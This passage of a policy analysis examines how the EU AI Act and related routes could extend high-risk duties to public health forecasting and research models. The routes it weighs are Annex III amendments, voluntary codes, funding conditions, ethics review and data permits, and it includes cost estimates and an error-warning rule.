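But the same review describes AI-specific regulation as "nascent and scarce", and the number of policies does not show whether any of them requires a ministry to test a forecast. Courts usually act only when someone brings a case, and North's residents would first have to discover how the ministry had calculated their share. If most of them belonged to an ethnic minority, they might have a claim under EU law on racial discrimination, but living in a neglected region would not be enough by itself.

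Scientific review has a mixed record. Published evaluations of ECDC's tools reported their weaknesses, and an agency that does this voluntarily may gain little from additional paperwork. However, Google's researchers had also published their method in *Nature* in 2009. Peer review assesses a method at submission, and the worst errors came years later.

Another objection is that member states run their own health systems, and an EU rule on how to divide vaccines between regions would intrude on national policy. Requiring a provider to document what its data measure would intrude much less. The ministry could still give South more supplies, but it would know that North's figures were incomplete.

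The most difficult objection for critics of the Act is that the error in the example does not depend on AI. An official with a spreadsheet could allocate supplies according to confirmed cases and harm the same 43 people, and the Act would not apply to the spreadsheet. But AI can make the mistake harder to see, because a planner can question a column headed "confirmed cases" more easily than a forecast that combines hundreds of variables. That gives lawmakers a reason to set stricter requirements for AI forecasts, but health authorities should check the data behind their spreadsheets too.

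The omission matters most when an authority allocates resources based on a tool's output with little further checking, as it might when distributing vaccines or setting budgets from a needs map. It matters less for outbreak detection, where analysts normally look for other evidence before acting on a signal. *Executive decision support for managing AI risk in public health* recommends particular caution when AI risk predictions determine resource allocation or programme eligibility. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover eligibility for public healthcare, but not the allocation of resources between regions.

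## Extending high-risk duties to public health research

Two gaps leave population-level health AI without high-risk duties. Once an authority uses version D, the regional forecasts for planning hospital beds, the AI Act covers it but does not class it as high-risk. Version C, the heart failure model in a university study, is exempt from the Act. The European Commission could close the gap for version D by adding a use to Annex III. It has no such power over version C, over which research funders, ethics committees and data access bodies have more influence.

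| Route | Who can act | Binding? | How soon | Reaches exempt research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New use in Annex III (Article 7) | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Yes | 2028 at the earliest | No |
| New area in Annex III, after a review under Article 112 | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Yes | Probably 2029 or later | Only if they also change Article 2 |
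| Code of conduct (Article 95) | Developers, users and their associations | No | Months | Yes, if the team signs up |
| Funding condition | Research funder | Yes, for grant holders | Next call for proposals | Yes |
| Ethics review | Ethics committee or the body that sets its rules | Yes, where the study needs approval | Next protocol | Yes |
| Health data permit | Access body | Yes, for permit holders | March 2029 under the EHDS | Yes, if the team needs the data |
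| National law | National parliament or ministry | Yes | Depends on the country | Yes, within limits set by EU law |

### Adding a use to Annex III

According to AI Act Explorer's *Article 7*, the Commission can add a use to Annex III by delegated act if the system is intended for an area the annex already lists and its risk is at least as great as that of the high-risk systems already there.

If the Commission drafted an entry for AI that public authorities use to divide health supplies, staff or beds between regions, it could fit under area 5, which covers access to essential public services, because patients in a region with too few beds have less access to health care. The entry might also fit under area 2, because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a directive that includes the health sector. An entry for epidemiological research as such would fit neither area.

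The condition on risk is harder to apply. Article 7(2) lists eleven criteria, and several favour an entry for version D. A faulty forecast can affect many people at once, and the harm can fall mainly on one group. Residents cannot opt out of their region's share, and the Commission must not treat damage to health as easily reversible. Other criteria weigh against an entry, since a planner can override the forecast and good forecasts may benefit the whole population.

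The Commission must also consider whether the use has already caused harm or significant concern, as shown, for example, by reports to national authorities. This criterion is harder to meet for population-level tools because their providers have no duty to report serious incidents, so the authorities may have few reports even if the tools often fail. Article 7 also allows "other reports", which a public health institute could supply by publishing the errors in its own forecasts.

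Article 7 does not specify whether a new use must be at least as risky as the least risky system in Annex III or as a typical one. Version D would meet the first standard more easily. Opponents of adding it to Annex III would probably challenge the Commission on this point.

It is also unclear when the Commission can start amending the list. According to AI Act Explorer, Article 7 applies to listed uses only from 2 December 2027, like the rest of the classification rules. But Article 97, in the original text archived as AGORA's *EU AI Act*, gives the Commission this power from 1 August 2024. The difference matters little in practice, because an entry adopted now would create no duties before December 2027.

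Before adopting an entry, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. After the usual objection period of three to six months, an entry adopted on 2 December 2027 would take effect between March and June 2028, unless Parliament or the Council blocked it.

An entry would impose all the high-risk duties, because Article 7 lets the Commission choose which uses are high-risk but not which duties apply to them. The provider of version D would have to affix a CE marking and design the system for human oversight, although neither suits a regional forecast well. The provider could at least assess its own compliance, and under Article 8 the requirements apply in light of a system's intended purpose.

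The exceptions for minor tasks could also lead to different treatment for two forecasts that planners would use in the same way. Version D estimates each person's risk and then adds up the estimates. This probably counts as profiling, which would rule out any exception. A competing product that forecast the same bed numbers from monthly totals would not profile anyone, so its provider could argue that it only performs a preparatory task.

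### Why research would stay exempt

Adding an entry to Annex III would not make version C high-risk, because under Article 2(6) the whole Regulation, including Annex III, "does not apply" to the model. The Commission also cannot change this exemption by delegated act. Article 97 lists every provision it may amend or supplement that way, and the research exemptions are not among them.

A new entry would still affect researchers who work on tools for authorities. A team can now test version D with hospital planners without approval, but under the entry it would need approval under Article 60 or a place in a regulatory sandbox. It would also need informed consent from the test's "subjects", whom the Act defines as people who participate in the test. The planners clearly participate. If the region's residents did too, the team could not realistically run the test, so the Commission should issue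 guidelines on whether residents count as subjects before adding the entry.

The same team would gain something in return, because it could then rely on Article 59 to reuse personal data in a sandbox.

### What the regular reviews can change

*Article 112* (European Commission) requires the Commission to check every year whether Annex III needs amending. The Commission completed its first check in 2026, and the report is available from the Council of the EU. The Portuguese government's digital portal posted a notice about it, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), dated 5 June. A month later, Parliament and the Council adopted the Digital Omnibus, which amended Annexes I and VIII but not Annex III.

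The yearly check is the best opportunity to propose an entry on regional allocation, because the Commission must take account of findings from "other relevant bodies or sources". The AI Office must also develop a participatory method for assessing which uses belong on the list. A health institute seeking an entry could submit examples of incorrect forecasts, with the number of people affected and the checks that would have caught each error.

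Adding a new area to Annex III, such as public health planning, would take longer. The European Commission has to report by 2 August 2028 on whether new areas are needed. Parliament and the Council would then have to pass a law, and the original Act took just over three years from proposal to adoption. That law could also narrow the two research exclusions, but Parliament and the Council left both in place when they amended the Act in July 2026.

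### Voluntary codes

Article 95 asks the AI Office and member states to encourage codes of conduct that apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to AI systems that are not high-risk. A single developer or an association of universities or health agencies can write one. Signatories can pick the duties that suit forecasts and leave out the CE marking.

Nobody can fine a signatory under the AI Act for breaking such a code, and the teams with the weakest methods have the least reason to join. A code would have more effect if health authorities agreed to use forecasts only from signatories. The Commission must evaluate the codes by 2 August 2028, so a code adopted in 2027 could provide evidence for that review on what these duties cost and whether following them reveals errors.

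### Funding conditions

A funder can make a duty binding by writing it into the grant agreement, whether or not the AI Act covers the project. It can also pay for the work and withhold the final payment if the team does not do it. This makes funding conditions the most practical route for version C, although they would not cover projects that universities or companies fund themselves.

EU funders already have some of the procedures and guidance they would need to extend high-risk duties to public health research. Applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, assess the ethical issues in their projects, including those that AI raises. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research, updated in 2025, hold researchers responsible for what they produce with such tools. Mantelero's note on fundamental rights impact assessments is also aimed at EU-funded researchers.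 None of these is a substitute for a grant condition that requires a team to report a health model's accuracy for each patient group.

Solaiman would go further and introduce guidelines and certification for health AI starting in the research phase, because it is unclear what standards, if any, development teams follow. The guidelines would suit version C. Certification would be harder to justify for a model that may never leave the university, because the team would need approval before it knew whether its idea worked.

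### Ethics committees

Ethics committees have guidance on research into groups, which Chassang and colleagues trace to international guidelines for epidemiological studies from 1991. The 2009 revision describes the unit of study as "a community or other group" rather than an individual. Guidelines from 2016 cover both clinical and epidemiological research.

A committee reviewing version C could therefore ask which patient groups the team will test the model on, how many cases it has for each group, and what will happen if a hospital wants to use the model. This would require no new law, because recital 25 (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) already holds exempt research to recognised ethical standards.

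Ethics committees are less likely to review version D. In many countries, researchers who use only regional totals do not need ethics approval, and a health authority that runs forecasts as a routine service may not count as doing research. Committees also do most of their work before a study begins, but a forecasting model may fail years later.

Chassang and colleagues conclude that AI in public health needs specific legal frameworks as well as ethical principles. Their argument is more persuasive for forecasts in routine use than for research that an ethics committee already reviews.

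### Data permits and national law

An access body under the EHDS could ask applicants how they will document their data and test their model. It would have considerable influence, since a team can't get records without a permit. But the EHDS sets no standard for a model's accuracy or fairness, so an access body that refused a permit because of a weak test plan might lose in court. Its legal position would be stronger if it asked for the plan to decide which records the team needs.

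Under recital 1 of the AI Act, member states may not restrict the development or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allows it. Article 2(11) makes an exception for laws that protect workers, but the Act has no similar clause for public health. A developer could therefore challenge a national law that imposed technical requirements on every health forecasting model.

A national rule on how ministries make decisions would be safer. A parliament could require a health ministry to publish its reasons before it cuts a region's share of supplies, whether the figures come from AI or a spreadsheet. A ministry could also adopt this rule itself, or put it in its contracts with developers, without a new law.

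### Which duties suit research

The high-risk duties assume that a provider supplies a finished product to a deployer. Some of these duties work just as well for a model in a scientific paper or a forecast for a whole region, but others need a substitute.

| Duty | Does it transfer? | Form in public health research |
|---|---|---|
| Data documentation | Yes | Data sheet with the source, the gaps and what the records are supposed to measure |
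| Subgroup testing | Yes | Results for each patient group or region |
| Statement of limits | Yes | Untested groups, how far ahead the forecast is reliable, uses to avoid |
| Version logs | Yes | Record of the code, data and model behind each result |
| Error reporting | Yes, with different triggers | Public correction and direct notice to known users |
| CE marking | No | Independent test on other data |
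| Human oversight of each case | No | Review before a forecast changes policy |
| Explanation to the person affected | No | Public explanation of each region's share |

Data documentation transfers most easily because researchers need the same information to interpret their results. Common formats already exist for part of it. Hussein and colleagues drew on seven projects, several of them on cancer, to build a toolkit that helps research projects choose standards for reusing health data. One of these standards, HealthDCAT-AP, is for describing data sets in catalogues so that other researchers can find them. It does not cover whether hospital admissions are a good measure of need, so the team would still have to document that itself.

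Subgroup testing should have a lower threshold in research than in a product. Unlike the maker of version A, the university would not have to prove that its model works well enough for a minority group. It could meet a reasonable research standard by reporting that version C found 28 of the group's 40 admissions, giving the interval, and stating that the true rate is uncertain. Other teams could then add their own cases.

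Version logs matter because a model often changes between the paper and its first practical use. If the university tests version C in March, retrains it in June and gives it to an authority in September, the published accuracy is for a different model from the one the authority received. The log lets the authority notice this. It does not have to record every prediction, though an event log for a high-risk product might.

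A research model may never cause a serious incident as the Act defines it, so error reporting needs other triggers. Suppose the team discovers after publication that one hospital reported a blood test in different units, which affected 3,000 of the 50,000 records. The team should rerun the analysis, publish the corrected results and tell everyone it knows to be using the model.

A CE marking would mean little for version C, which is not for sale and may be changed by its developers every week. An independent team's test of the published model on patients from another country would be better evidence of whether it works.

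### Reviewing a forecast before it changes policy

Doctors can check a patient's score by examining the patient, but planners have nobody to examine when a model predicts that a region will need 300 beds. Oversight therefore has to take place before the authority acts on the forecast.

A review should start automatically when a forecast would change a region's beds or supplies by more than a set amount, such as 10%. The reviewers should include someone from outside the modelling team and someone from the region that would lose resources. They would compare the forecast with a measure from separate records, such as deaths at home from heart failure, and check whether people in that region face more barriers to being counted in the data. The authority would then publish its decision and reasons.

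The comparison with another source matters most, because an official who sees only the forecast cannot tell which cases are missing from its data.

### A plan for versions C and D

The plan below applies only the duties that suit each model. The hours are illustrative and are for a team that already has its data and a working model.

| Stage | Version C | Hours | Version D | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
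| Design | Data sheet, list of patient groups to test, version log | 20 | Data sheet for each region, independent measure of need, rule for reporting errors | 30 |
| Publication | Results for each group, statement of limits, contact for errors | 25 | Archive of dated forecasts, accuracy for each region, statement of limits | 20 |
| Hand-over | Comparison with the high-risk requirements, list of missing tests, agreement on roles | 40 | Trial run with planners, policy review procedure, monitoring agreement | 50 |
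| Total | | 85 | | 100 |

A full-time researcher works roughly 1,600 hours a year, so either plan would take about 2% of one person's time over three years. Running version D afterwards might take another five hours a month.

#### Version C

At the design stage, the team writes down why it treats admission as a sign of worsening heart failure and which patients that choice may miss. It lists the patient groups before seeing any results, so that it cannot report only the groups where the model does well.

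The statement of limits goes into the paper and the code repository. It could state that the team trained the model on data from patients at three hospitals, had too few minority patients for a precise result, and did not test it on anyone under 18. It should also state that the model is for research, not for decisions about patients.

The work at hand-over depends on how the health authority plans to use the model. If the authority plans to allocate home monitoring with it, the model becomes version B and someone must take on all the duties of a provider. The 40 hours would cover only identifying what is missing, and meeting those duties could take far longer. The university and the authority should therefore agree in writing who the provider is before transferring any files. If the authority only wants regional totals, the hand-over can follow the plan for version D.

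#### Version D

The data sheet for version D should compare how completely each region records its admissions. A region whose hospitals report three months late will appear to need fewer beds than it does. The team should also save and date every forecast before the actual figures arrive, so that nobody can later replace a poor forecast with a better one.

The rule for reporting errors can be simple. Suppose version D gives each region a monthly range that should contain the actual number of admissions about 80% of the time. Over a year, a region should have nine or ten months inside the range. The team could agree to issue a public warning if a region has five or fewer.

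The chance of a false warning for a region where the model works as intended comes from the binomial formula:

P(5 or fewer) = Σ C(12, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹²⁻ᵏ, for k = 0 to 5 ≈ 0.4%

Here k is the number of months inside the range, and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k months out of 12. With 20 regions, the chance of at least one false warning in a year is about 7.5%, which a small team could manage. If the range for one region contained the actual figure only 40% of the time, the rule would catch the problem in about two years out of three.

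These figures assume that an error in one month does not make an error in the next more likely. In practice, a bad winter can push several months outside the range, so false warnings would be more common. The rule also compares forecasts only with recorded admissions, so it would miss people who never reached a hospital. The plan therefore includes an independent measure of need.

At hand-over, the planners should run version D alongside their usual method for a few months without relying on it. The monitoring agreement then needs to state who checks the forecasts each month, who pays for the checks after the research grant ends and who can withdraw the model.

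### Academic freedom

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research from constraint and requires respect for academic freedom. A rule that required a team to get permission before building or publishing a model would interfere with both. A documentation requirement would interfere much less, because the team could still choose its question and method and draw its own conclusions.

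If every major funder adopted the same condition, a researcher who disagreed with it would have no other major funder to apply to. Funders should therefore let teams explain why a duty does not suit their project. For example, a historian who uses AI to read nineteenth-century death registers has no reason to plan for a hand-over to a health authority.

### Cost to small teams

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act already overregulates high-risk AI and that the Digital Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time. On that view, extending the high-risk duties to public health research would repeat the overregulation on a larger scale.

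The legislative record partly supports this objection. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union concedes that delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected (recital 2), and that strict training duties particularly burdened smaller enterprises (recital 8). A funder that demanded data sheets without providing a template would create the same problem for universities.

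But these arguments are stronger against copying the full set of duties than against adopting a few. At an assumed €50 an hour, the plans for versions C and D would cost €4,250 and €5,000, compared with about €29,000 a year per system in the Commission's 2021 study. The comparison is rough, and neither plan includes collecting more patient records, which could cost more than everything else. Losing two weeks' work would still be noticeable for a team of two, so the grant should cover it.

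In recital 9, the European Union recognises that AI systems outside the high-risk class can also produce harmful bias, but Article 4a does not require anyone to check for it. Research funders could make such checks a condition of funding without imposing them on every developer in Europe.

### Delay in an outbreak

In an epidemic, a forecast that arrives a week late may be useless, so any duty the team must complete before releasing its forecast would do harm. Most of the duties in the plan do not have to be completed before release. The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub kept its weekly forecasts for later evaluation, so public records need not prevent fast work.

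The review before a policy change is more difficult, because it delays the decision. An authority could act on the forecast in part at once and do the rest after the review. In the earlier example, the ministry has 200 courses of treatment, and the forecast gives North only 29% of them. If the ministry sends out 100 courses immediately, North gets 29 and South gets 71. If a review then finds that each region has 100 patients, the ministry can send 71 of the remaining courses to North and 29 to South, which is enough to treat every patient.

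The drawback is that 100 patients wait for the review, including some who would have received treatment on the first day. If the drug works only within two days of the first symptoms, a three-day review would be too slow and the ministry should send everything at once. For hospital beds or vaccines, which an authority plans weeks ahead, a short review would rarely lead to deaths.

### Paper compliance

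A team can complete all the required paperwork and still produce a bad model. Google's flu estimates were wrong even though its method was published, and outsiders exposed the error by comparing the estimates with official figures.

Funders and authorities should therefore favour duties that produce something others can check. An archive of dated forecasts is hard to fake once the actual figures are public, while a paragraph promising to "consider fairness" is easy to write. A funder could also pick a few projects each year and pay another team to rerun the published code. If that team cannot use the data sheet and version log to reproduce the results for each patient group, the documents are inadequate, even if they look complete.
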